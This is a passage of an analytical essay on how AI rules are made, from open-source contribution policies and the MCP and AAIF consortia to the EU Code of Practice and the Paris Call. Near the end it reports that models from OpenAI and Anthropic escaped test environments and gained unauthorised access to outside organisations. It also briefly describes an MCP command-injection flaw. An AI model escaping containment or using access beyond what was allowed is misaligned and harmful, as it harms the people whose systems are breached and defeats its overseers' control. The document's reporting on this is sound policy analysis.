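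A milder form of exit is for maintainers to ban AI from their own packages. Hertzog hoped they could do this, and proposals C and F expressly allowed it. Haber's text has no such clause. Debian's maintainers already have wide discretion over their packages, so they may be able to ban AI anyway, but a contributor could object that the project has decided against special rules for AI.

### What other projects have written down

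The most thorough survey is by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found AI policies in 245. They added 36 from other well-known projects and classified all 281 by hand. When two of them independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the judgements. Zacchiroli also seconded Nussbaum's proposal at Debian.

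Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Two thirds require a high level of human involvement. Nearly half (48.8%) require disclosure, and only 4.6% state that contributors need not disclose, so Debian's rule is unusual on that point. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% favoured allowing AI. The rise may come from the larger sample as much as from any change in opinion, but it does not support the impression that open-source projects are becoming less willing to accept AI-written code.

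These percentages cover only projects with written policies. The researchers found no policy for about seven in eight of the popular projects, whose maintainers presumably decide case by case. They recorded what each policy contains but not who adopted it, so it is unclear whether councils set stricter rules than maintainers or members do.

Rules also change as they spread. The Apache Software Foundation recommended a "Generated-by" label in June 2023. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes how OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software, adopted the label in 2025, made it compulsory and added a second label for lighter use of AI. Apache's members had no say in that change. OpenInfra was not bound by Apache's milder rule and could easily disagree with it by adopting a stricter version.

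### Rules that nobody can check

A maintainer usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change. Geiger conceded in his proposal that the ban could be hard to enforce, and called it a statement of intent that members would follow in good faith.

Suppose a project bans AI-written code, but using a model would save a packager 100 hours a year and the project would notice only one year in fifty. Even if expulsion were as bad for the packager as losing 1,000 hours, the expected loss would be only 20 hours a year. Fear of getting caught will not keep this person from using the model. Packagers who obey do so because they agree with the ban or think the project had the right to adopt it. So how a project makes such a rule probably matters more than it would for a rule that a computer can check, such as how to format code.

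A ban on AI-written code that can't be enforced still gives maintainers a reason to reject a suspicious change without a long argument. It may also shift blame to the contributor. The GCC compiler project declines legally significant contributions that contain AI output, and a Slashdot commenter argued that this protects the project if a court later finds copied code, because the contributor would have broken the rule. That is a layman's view of the law, but it explains why a project might want a rule it can't enforce. Hora and colleagues found that the most common measures against low-quality AI work are closing pull requests (proposed changes) aggressively and blocking users. Maintainers can do both based on the quality of the work alone.

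Disclosure rules have the same weakness. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compares disclosure in 11 quantum-computing projects and 8 other scientific ones. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of the 2026 pull requests disclosed AI help. In the median project of the other group, 4.56% did, although all eight projects in that group ask for disclosure. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. The gap is wide, but it doesn't give a rate of concealment, because the estimate counts projects and the disclosure figures count pull requests. One person can also distort the disclosure figures. In one project, half of the year's commits (recorded changes) carried a disclosure, and one maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

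The kernel's tags can't have been complete either, since contributors reported their own AI use and at least one maintainer was deleting the tags. Some contributors will have forgotten the tag, and others may have left it out on purpose. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) cites research in which developers emphasised, hid or were vague about their use of AI depending on what they expected others to think.

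Incomplete disclosure of AI use distorts comparisons between tagged and untagged patches. Suppose contributors used AI for 400 of 1,000 patches but tagged only 100, and that 9% of AI-assisted patches later need repair, against 6% of the rest. The untagged group then contains 300 AI-assisted patches, of which 27 need repair, and 600 others, of which 36 do, for a combined rate of 7%. The measured difference is therefore two percentage points instead of three. If the careful contributors are the ones who tag, the measured difference could disappear.

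So the maintainers who called the data flawed had a point, but so does LPAR, because without the tag nobody can easily find out later whether AI-written code caused a given defect. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, could measure how often kernel code needs repair only because developers routinely record which earlier change each fix corrects. Fixes tagged this way rose from about 1,200 a month in 2025 to between 2,300 and 3,200 a month from April to September 2026, so knowing what AI adds and breaks has become more urgent just as the kernel project stopped recording the information needed to find out. Covering letters survive in mailing-list archives, but matching them to code is slow.

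### Speed, acceptance and changing course

A vote of all members can be faster than a council decision. Debian took 36 days from the start of formal discussion to the end of voting, while Gentoo's council took 47 days from proposal to decision. The slow part for Debian was agreeing to hold a vote. A council can act while most of a project's members would still prefer to wait, which helps if the project needs an answer but is a drawback if the members have good reason to hesitate.

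Gentoo has the simplest rule, though not always the easiest one to follow. It forbids any content made with the help of a language model, which, read strictly, includes a comment whose spelling a model corrected. Debian's proposal D leaves contributors to judge when to mark their work. Its drafters noticed that some editors complete lines of code with AI without the programmer realising it.

Debian's ballots measured how many people disagreed, which the other methods can't do. A unanimous vote by seven council members shows only that those seven agreed, and the kernel's mailing list shows that some maintainers objected but not how many. Debian's developers know that about two fifths of those who voted for either preferred the climate statement to the winning text, so the people who now run the project can't claim that the matter is settled. Whether the vote also made the losers more willing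 to comply is unknown, because the winning rule requires almost nobody to give anything up. A better test would be a project whose members voted for a ban, with disclosure figures from before and after.

Most of these rules are easy to undo. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised 51% of the files. The kernel's tag lasted eight months. Gentoo's council can lift its ban at a meeting. Geiger's proposal would have been harder to undo, because adding or removing a clause in Debian's Social Contract takes a three-to-one majority. With 400 people voting, 101 could have kept the ban in place against the other 299. Haber's text only states Debian's current position, which a simple majority can replace, and Haber has suggested reviewing it in about two years.

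## Industry consortia: paid seats, open protocols and outside critics

A company usually gets its vote in an industry consortium by paying a membership fee, whereas Debian's developers earn theirs by working on the project. The consortium's rules can still affect people who never joined.

### What a fee buys

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many open-source projects, has a fund that pays for AI projects in finance. Under the charter in *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, "Premier" members pay $100,000 a year, commit for two years and appoint one representative each to the governing board. Approved non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies can join for free but get no seat on the board.

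Half of the representatives make a quorum, and a simple majority at the meeting decides. On a board of eight, three members could pass a budget at a meeting of four. Changing the charter requires the Linux Foundation's consent and the votes of two thirds of the whole board, or six of the eight. Board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise.

Other clauses restrain the members. A parent company and its subsidiaries can appoint only one representative between them. Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices or shut others out, so members must follow the Linux Foundation's antitrust policy, and the board may not exclude an applicant on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds. The Linux Foundation or its affiliate holds the trademarks, so a member can't claim a project's name as its own. These clauses protect companies from one another, but they don't help a bank customer whose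 loan application goes wrong because of the fund's software.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, is the same kind of fund with higher fees, which it publishes. It hosts software for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by using other programs.

| Tier | Yearly fee for an existing Linux Foundation member | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
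| Platinum (eight places, none left) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, which Gold members fill by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Working groups; may nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | None | Working groups and events, without a vote or a board seat |

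The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). A ninth company can't buy the same seat. AAIF grew quickly, to 188 member organisations about four months after the launch, but the eight Platinum members keep their guaranteed seats however many others join.

The board, chaired by David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch the meetings or the recordings. To be admitted, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members (five of eight) and then the board's approval, under AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Project Proposals*. Rejected applicants get written reasons and can reapply after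 three months if they have made progress.

That is more openness than JTC 21 offers, but in some cases it comes late. In September 2026, Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, used *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) to announce an easier entry route for young projects and ask readers to criticise it in public, but the board and the committee had already approved it. Surtani did promise yearly counts of how many projects enter, advance and leave, which would give critics something to check.

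### Who can change the protocol

AAIF's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and donated it to the foundation a year later. The foundation's board does not write the protocol. Under MCP's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, none are reserved for companies, and there are no term limits.

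Six Core Maintainers steer the specification. Two Lead Maintainers rank above them, and can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to these rules, which two thirds of the Core Maintainers and an affiliate of the Linux Foundation must then approve. The Core Maintainers therefore can't vote to abolish the veto unless a Lead Maintainer proposes it.

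Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), announced Delimarsky's appointment in April 2026, along with that of an Amazon engineer as a Core Maintainer. An OpenAI engineer is also a Core Maintainer. So Anthropic has one of eight Platinum seats on the board that handles money and admissions, but its employees currently hold both vetoes over the protocol. Open-source projects often leave the last word to their founders, as Linux does with Torvalds, and the rules expect Lead Maintainers to explain their reasoning in public. The veto also belongs to the individual, so a Lead Maintainer who left Anthropic for a competitor would keep it.

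It is unclear how much the move to the foundation changed. Nalley says it made possible MCP Apps, a joint Anthropic and OpenAI extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat. The public index of the Model Context Protocol dates that proposal to 21 November 2025, eighteen days before the foundation's launch. The two companies may have known that the move was coming, but their cooperation had begun under the old arrangement. The protocol's basic governance rules also predate the foundation, as they date from the summer of 2025.

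### Two security problems

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol, but under its *SEP Guidelines* a proposal needs a sponsor to proceed. The author has to persuade the working group for that subject to sponsor the proposal. Core Maintainers can sponsor one themselves but generally don't. The author also has to build a working prototype. The Core Maintainers then accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. A proposal that finds no sponsor in 180 days becomes "dormant".

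Delimarsky made a successful security proposal before he became a Lead Maintainer. Some AI applications let people install an MCP server, the program that links the application to a tool, with one click. An attacker could send a link with a doctored configuration that ran harmful commands on the victim's computer. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that applications must get the user's explicit consent before running any installation command. The proposal has "Final" status, the last stage of the process.

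Researchers from the security company OX Security had less success when they sought a change to MCP in 2026. When an application starts an MCP server on the user's own machine, it passes along a command that is supposed to start the server. The command runs even if no server starts, so an attacker who can slip in a different command gets an error message only after that command has run. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that OX wanted changes to the protocol itself, such as running commands in a sealed environment and making developers opt in to the dangerous mode. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". It left the design alone but revised its security guidance to recommend caution.

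Anthropic's answer is defensible. The interface exists to start programs, and GitHub's installation had checks that withstood OX's tests, so developers can protect their users. But OX also reported more than 30 flaws that software makers accepted, including more than ten serious ones that they patched, which suggests that many developers don't add such checks. Most of the evidence comes from OX, which sells security products.

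Who gave the answer matters more for legitimacy. MCP had belonged to the foundation since December, but both reports describe a refusal by Anthropic, and neither mentions a vote of the Core Maintainers. An outside researcher who wants such a vote can start with the Security Interest Group, which the MCP project set up to vet threats and pass them to the right working group. If a working group's leader closes the proposal, its author can appeal to the Core Maintainers. If they reject it, the author can revise it or write a competing one, but the guidelines allow no further appeal. At the IETF, the same researcher could appeal to three more levels after the chairs.

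Two cases are too few to show that insiders do better. Delimarsky proposed that applications add a consent screen, while OX's ideas would have changed how existing servers start and might have broken many of them.

### A consortium with charities on the board

AAIF admits charities for free but gives them no vote. The Partnership on AI went further by promising equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practice for AI. Of the designs in this section, it comes closest to giving affected people a share of control.

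Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to create and enforce accountability for harms to human rights. It warned at the time that ethics would not be enough without binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In its letter to the partnership's leaders, Access Now said it had learned from the other members but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and too little change in how the technology companies behaved. The partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the partnership worked closely with companies to adjust their behaviour.

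Outsiders had no way to tell who was right. VentureBeat noted that the partnership published its members' names but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to its policy papers. The partnership had publicly asked governments for special visas for AI researchers and opposed using algorithms to decide which defendants to release before trial. Visas help technology companies hire, and the big ones did not depend on selling pretrial software, so neither position showed whether charities could make the companies accept something that hurt their business.

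The partnership lost some credibility when Access Now resigned, but the departure of a large corporate donor would have reduced its funding. Equal board seats don't remove that difference. However, one resignation is weak evidence about the other charities, many of which stayed.

A few months after the resignation, the partnership's acting executive director stressed the value of a community that spans sectors (Finlay 2021, *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*). The partnership's later documents are more specific. In 2023 it published guidance for companies that release large AI models and a framework for AI-generated images, audio and video, with OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC among the framework's first supporters. Supporters also write case studies about how they apply the framework. Outsiders can compare these with what the companies do, which wasn't possible with an anonymous position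 paper, but a supporter that ignores the framework risks embarrassment at most.

### MLCommons and the choice of a yardstick

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, first became known for tests of how fast computers run AI. In 2023 it formed a working group on safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with researchers from universities including Stanford and Eindhoven. The group wrote AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons released in December 2024. It puts thousands of prompts to a chatbot and counts how many answers break the group's rules.

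The working group chose twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy violations and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons publishes the categories but keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents critics from inspecting the exact prompts behind a grade.

The group also set the thresholds for the five grades in version 1.0, most of which compare a product with a reference system based on existing models. A product is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating answers as the reference, "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, "Good" if it gives fewer than that, and "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, with violations in less than 0.1% of answers.

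Suppose a chatbot gives 250 violating answers to 10,000 prompts. If the reference system gives 200, the limit for "Good" is 300, and the chatbot passes. If the group had chosen a safer reference that gives 100, the same chatbot would have 2.5 times as many violations and get "Fair". Engineers can count violations, but the count doesn't determine which reference to use. A relative scale gives developers a target that existing products have already reached, but a parent can't use it to judge whether 250 violations are acceptable when some of the prompts are about self-harm.

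The categories matter as much as the thresholds. The first version tested answers to single prompts, so a model could earn a high grade even if the company also used it to rank job applicants in a way that was unfair to deaf people. Anyone who wants a new category has to persuade the working group, whose members include developers of the products it grades.

| | Partnership on AI | AAIF and MCP | MLCommons |
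|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Members and finished papers, rarely who shaped them | Technical Committee meetings, proposals and comments on them | Hazard categories, grading scale and grades, but not the official prompts |
| What they can join | Charities can become partners | Anyone can write a proposal; non-profits can join free | Outside researchers can join the working group |
| How they can object | As a partner, or in public | Comments on a proposal; a rival proposal | Arguments in the working group, or published criticism |
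| What is left after a refusal | Resigning | An appeal to the Core Maintainers if a group leader closed the proposal; otherwise a revised proposal or a separate version | A rival benchmark |

The Frontier Model Forum, which has no outside members, is narrower than any of these.

### Can anyone decline?

Mueller and Yoo's *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) offers the best general defence of private rules. They argue that the people who build a technology know what will work and can respond quickly when it changes. Since adoption is voluntary, rival standards can compete and a bad one will lose users. Mueller and Yoo concede that industry may capture the process and that the people with the deepest knowledge often have interests that diverge from the public's. They reply that no real institution is ideal, so critics should compare private standards with regulation as it actually works. That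 is fair, and the EU's experience with JTC 21 suggests that a public mandate does not ensure that standards arrive on time. But private rules might also reduce public support for a law, in which case the two would not be separate options.

The first part of the defence holds up well in AAIF. Requiring a working prototype filters out ideas that look good only on paper, and by 2026 all the leading AI companies had a reason to make the protocol work with their competitors' products. AAIF's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* summarises a public discussion in which maintainers credited a neutral forum where even competitors can share their experience. The maintainers have an interest in saying so, but the wide adoption of MCP supports their claim.

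The claim that anyone may decline is weaker because MCP has succeeded. Suppose there are five AI assistants and twenty tools. Without a shared protocol, connecting every assistant to every tool takes 5 × 20 = 100 separate connectors. With one, each product implements the protocol once, for a total of 25 implementations. A toolmaker who dislikes a clause in MCP can refuse it, but must then write five connectors instead of one and persuade five companies to accept them. Refusing or leaving MCP becomes harder with each assistant that adopts it, because the toolmaker has another connector to write and another company to persuade.

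Copying MCP is legally easy. Contributors keep their copyright but license code and specifications under the Apache License, an open-source licence that also covers their patents. The Linux Foundation's affiliate sets the rules for using the project's name, so a fork would probably need a new one. The fork would also be useless until the large assistants supported it. OX Security, for example, could publish a safer version but could not make ChatGPT or Claude connect to it.

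Large companies can influence MCP by threatening to leave. If Google or OpenAI stopped supporting it, the maintainers would notice at once, so the Lead Maintainers have a strong reason to avoid a veto that a big implementer can't accept. This is a check on Anthropic that doesn't depend on any charter. Someone whose files are stolen through a badly installed server can't make that threat. They may never have heard of MCP, and can only hope that a company with influence has the same complaint.

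Benchmarks are easier to refuse than protocols. A developer can skip AILuminate and publish results from other tests, and a rival benchmark doesn't have to be compatible with anything else. That would change if large buyers required a grade of "Good", because the working group's choice of reference system would then determine which companies could sell to them.

### Bargains that leave no minutes

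A charter is good evidence of who can block a decision, and it can show that some people cannot. An Associate member of AAIF, for example, cannot outvote anyone. Recorded meetings also show the arguments that members are willing to make in public.

The MCP index doesn't show how often outsiders' proposals fail. It lists 44 proposals, 43 of them final and one accepted, and no rejections. The acceptance rate would be high if the project had received 50 serious proposals and low if it had received 500, but the index would look the same. The proposals' numbers don't reveal the total, because they come from a sequence that also counts ordinary corrections. A patient researcher could go through the public discussion threads to count the failed proposals and identify their authors' employers.

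In September 2026 the Model Context Protocol project changed its release schedule and its rules on who may sponsor a proposal. According to the project's blog, the Core Maintainers had worked through the questions about releases together at a conference in Europe, and one of them then wrote up the result. The write-up is public and anyone could comment on it, but people who could not afford the trip saw the text after the people with votes had discussed it. The project has a stricter rule for working groups, whose leaders it expects to publish meeting notes within 48 hours.

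A veto can also work without anyone using it. Suppose a Lead Maintainer privately tells a contributor that their proposal will never pass, and the contributor drops it. The record would contain no veto, no vote and perhaps no proposal, and the project would look harmonious in its public minutes. Interviews with people who gave up or a former maintainer's account could reveal such cases, but a company's instructions to its own employee would usually stay inside the company.

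## Safety rules for the most capable models

A developer loses little by refusing a benchmark, but the most capable AI models could harm people who have never used them. Before releasing such a model, its developer has to decide how thoroughly to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, how much danger is acceptable, how to stop thieves from copying it, and whom to tell after an accident. Small groups have written most of the existing rules for these decisions.

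The most detailed rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of work. The AI Act places duties on every company that provides them in the EU, and further duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

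### Thirteen drafters

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, invited independent experts to apply in July 2024 and chose thirteen of them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests in the outcome) and a balance of gender and geography. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three influential members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had raised concerns about the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

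The thirteen had more control over their text than any convenor in JTC 21. Other participants could comment on the drafts but not vote on them, and the thirteen did not need consensus. Afterwards, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, checked whether the Code was adequate.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses across three rounds of drafting, according to its closing message to participants, which CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reproduces. That is about 530 responses a round, few enough for thirteen people to read. But no public record matches the responses to changes in the text, so outsiders can't tell whose comments changed it.

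The speed of the work also limited who could comment. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and comments were due by 15 January, so a charity with one policy officer had to read it over Christmas. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and technical demands to be barriers.

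### What changed between drafts

In the second draft, the chairs mainly clarified the text, added detail and adjusted duties to the size of the provider. The third draft, in March 2025, had a simpler structure but drew the strongest objection from legislators. It required developers to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy to an optional list.

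A group of MEPs, including people who had negotiated the AI Act, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. ANSA (2025) quotes them as saying that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament and governments had agreed, and calling this a "dangerous, undemocratic move". Fortune (2025) reports that they blamed lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Their argument doesn't depend on the cause, because the drafters' mandate was to explain how to meet legal duties, and that doesn't include removing part of a duty.

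The final chapter keeps the four risks compulsory and also directs developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft, but the drafters merged several, so the count is a poor guide to its strictness. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that in July two leading MEPs, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the Code as timely and practical. The legislators seem to have won back some of what they had lost.

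The public did not see the last stage of drafting, because the AI Office published no drafts between the third and the final text. The final text appeared four months after the third draft and 23 days before the duties began.

### Who sets the thresholds

The finished chapter treats the four tasks very differently.

| Task | What the chapter requires | Who makes the main choice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Tests by the developer and by qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find an evaluator | The developer, which also appoints the evaluators |
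| Setting risk thresholds | Written risk levels, and criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable | The developer |
| Securing models | Protection against outside criminals, insiders and other expected attackers | The developer, within a list of security objectives |
| Reporting incidents | A first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The drafters |

The drafters set firm rules on reporting, where a deadline is a small burden on developers and no one defends concealment. They left developers to decide how much danger is acceptable. A coalition that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell had asked for stricter rules. Pulse Z, a small news site, lists the coalition's demands: mandatory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems, clear levels beyond which a model is too dangerous to use, and ways to deal with unforeseen risks. The coalition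 got mandatory independent checks, with the two exceptions in the table, but no common level of danger.

The chairs had a reasonable excuse for not giving a number. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a given model will cause a disaster, so a number would have implied knowledge that no one has. And if the thirteen had decided how much danger 450 million people should accept, they would have been treating their expertise as a right to rule, which Estlund objects to.

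If regulators don't set risk thresholds, the choice falls to the companies, whose claim to make it is even weaker. Thresholds that each developer sets alone also don't limit the total risk. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their model causes a disaster, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Over ten years it is about 9.5%. Each company could defend its own threshold as cautious, but nobody would have chosen the 9.5%. The AI Office is better placed to choose, because developers must send it their risk frameworks and it answers indirectly to elected politicians. It could start by rejecting frameworks whose thresholds are clearly too loose, without publishing a precise number.

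### Access for developers, and objections from all sides

The AI Office openly announced separate workshops for model providers with the chairs, in addition to the meetings for everyone. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the Act makes these companies the Code's main addressees, and the call for participants promised to share minutes with everyone who took part. By the end of March 2025, the timetable had reached a fourth round of provider workshops.

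Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl used interviews and lobbying papers to investigate how the Code was made. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that civil society groups could often respond only with emoji reactions on an online platform. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also went to the European Ombudsman over conflicts of interest in the making of the Code in June 2025, six weeks before the complaint about JTC 21.

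The more serious allegation, made by Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) at the end of June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, is that in the months after the last public draft the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Workshops with published dates are defensible, because the chairs needed to learn what developers know about their models. Showing near-final wording only to the companies it will govern is much harder to defend, because by then the remaining questions are mostly about how strict to be. The allegation comes from critics of the process, but the Commission could have disproved it by publishing a fourth draft.

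Industry complained that the Code went too far. In a confidential paper obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, and companies pressed for a delay, which the Commission refused. Virkkunen replied that the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She was encouraging companies to sign, but critics might cite the same words as evidence that industry had too much influence over the Code.

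Criticism from both sides does not show that the Code is balanced, because a company that expects drafters to meet it halfway has an incentive to call a mild text extreme. Comparing the wording of each draft with the companies' requests would be better evidence. Researchers can do this for the three public drafts and the lobbying papers that have leaked, but not for requests made in private meetings.

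### Who signed

The day after the code of practice was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign it, and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, while Meta had refused.

The Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Besides those five, they are Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

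Counting signatures overstates how many companies accepted the safety rules, because the safety chapter has no practical effect on a small company whose models pose no systemic risk. The signatures that matter are those of the half-dozen or so leading developers. All the large American ones except Meta signed, at least for safety. That is a good result for a voluntary text, but it is weak evidence that the Code is demanding, because companies sign more readily when they set the thresholds themselves.

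Companies that sign the Code also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which aims to apply the Code consistently. Many disputes about the Code will concern the meaning of phrases such as "adequately qualified", and the companies will discuss these in the taskforce, without the thousand other participants in the drafting.

### The first months of enforcement

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers cover new models first, and a year later they will extend to models that were already on the market.

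The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Outsiders can now use them to report a developer, but not to challenge the wording of the Code.

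Two incidents over the summer made the requests more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had signed the Code. OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The reporting rule therefore seems to have worked at least once, but the containment rules did not prevent either incident.

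OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office then used its new powers to ask about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

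A case would test both the Code's reach and the companies' conduct. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that models which escape during tests are outside the law. If they are right, the safety rules are weakest at the stage when a model is least understood. People whose systems a model breaks into are harmed whether or not the developer has released it. The Commission could answer that the escapes show a failure to assess risk. No expert committee can settle that dispute, because it depends on what Parliament and governments meant by "research".

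### The developers' own forum

The Frontier Model Forum works on the same four tasks without a law behind it. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. Representatives of its members make up its board, and it has no equivalent of the Code's independent chairs. The Forum publishes technical reports and short briefs on subjects such as writing a company safety framework, testing for biological and cyber risks, and defining thresholds. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

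That agreement may be its most useful product. If one developer learns that a certain trick makes models explain how to grow a pathogen, the others need to know within days, and they will speak more freely to each other than to the public. But because the reports are secret, no outsider can check whether a company reported a problem that would have embarrassed it.

The Forum's public documents set no penalty for a member that ignores its advice. But Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, group the Forum with bodies whose guidance often works like a formal standard in practice. Its reports may gain similar force if regulators and evaluators start to treat them as the state of the art. Developers would then have written some of the criteria the AI Office uses to judge them, although no one voted to give them that role.

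### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four research and civil society groups as its first signatories. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

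The wording on independent evaluation is strict for signatories as a whole but looser for developers. One passage commits all signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. In the passage on their own conduct, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that sees no need for outside testers can decline them without breaking its promise. Developers made firmer promises elsewhere, including to build ways of shutting models down during training and internal use.

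The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared risk limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks teeth. Still, a declaration can lead to firmer commitments, and this one promises a common evaluation framework, a public store of test results and protection for whistleblowers. The signatories could make these promises checkable by setting a date for the first shared results.

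| Developer | EU Code | Frontier Model Forum by 2024 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Founder | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Founder | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Founder | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Founder | Not listed |
| Amazon | Signed | Joined 2024 | Not listed |
| Meta | Refused | Joined 2024 | Not listed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | No | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | No | Not listed |

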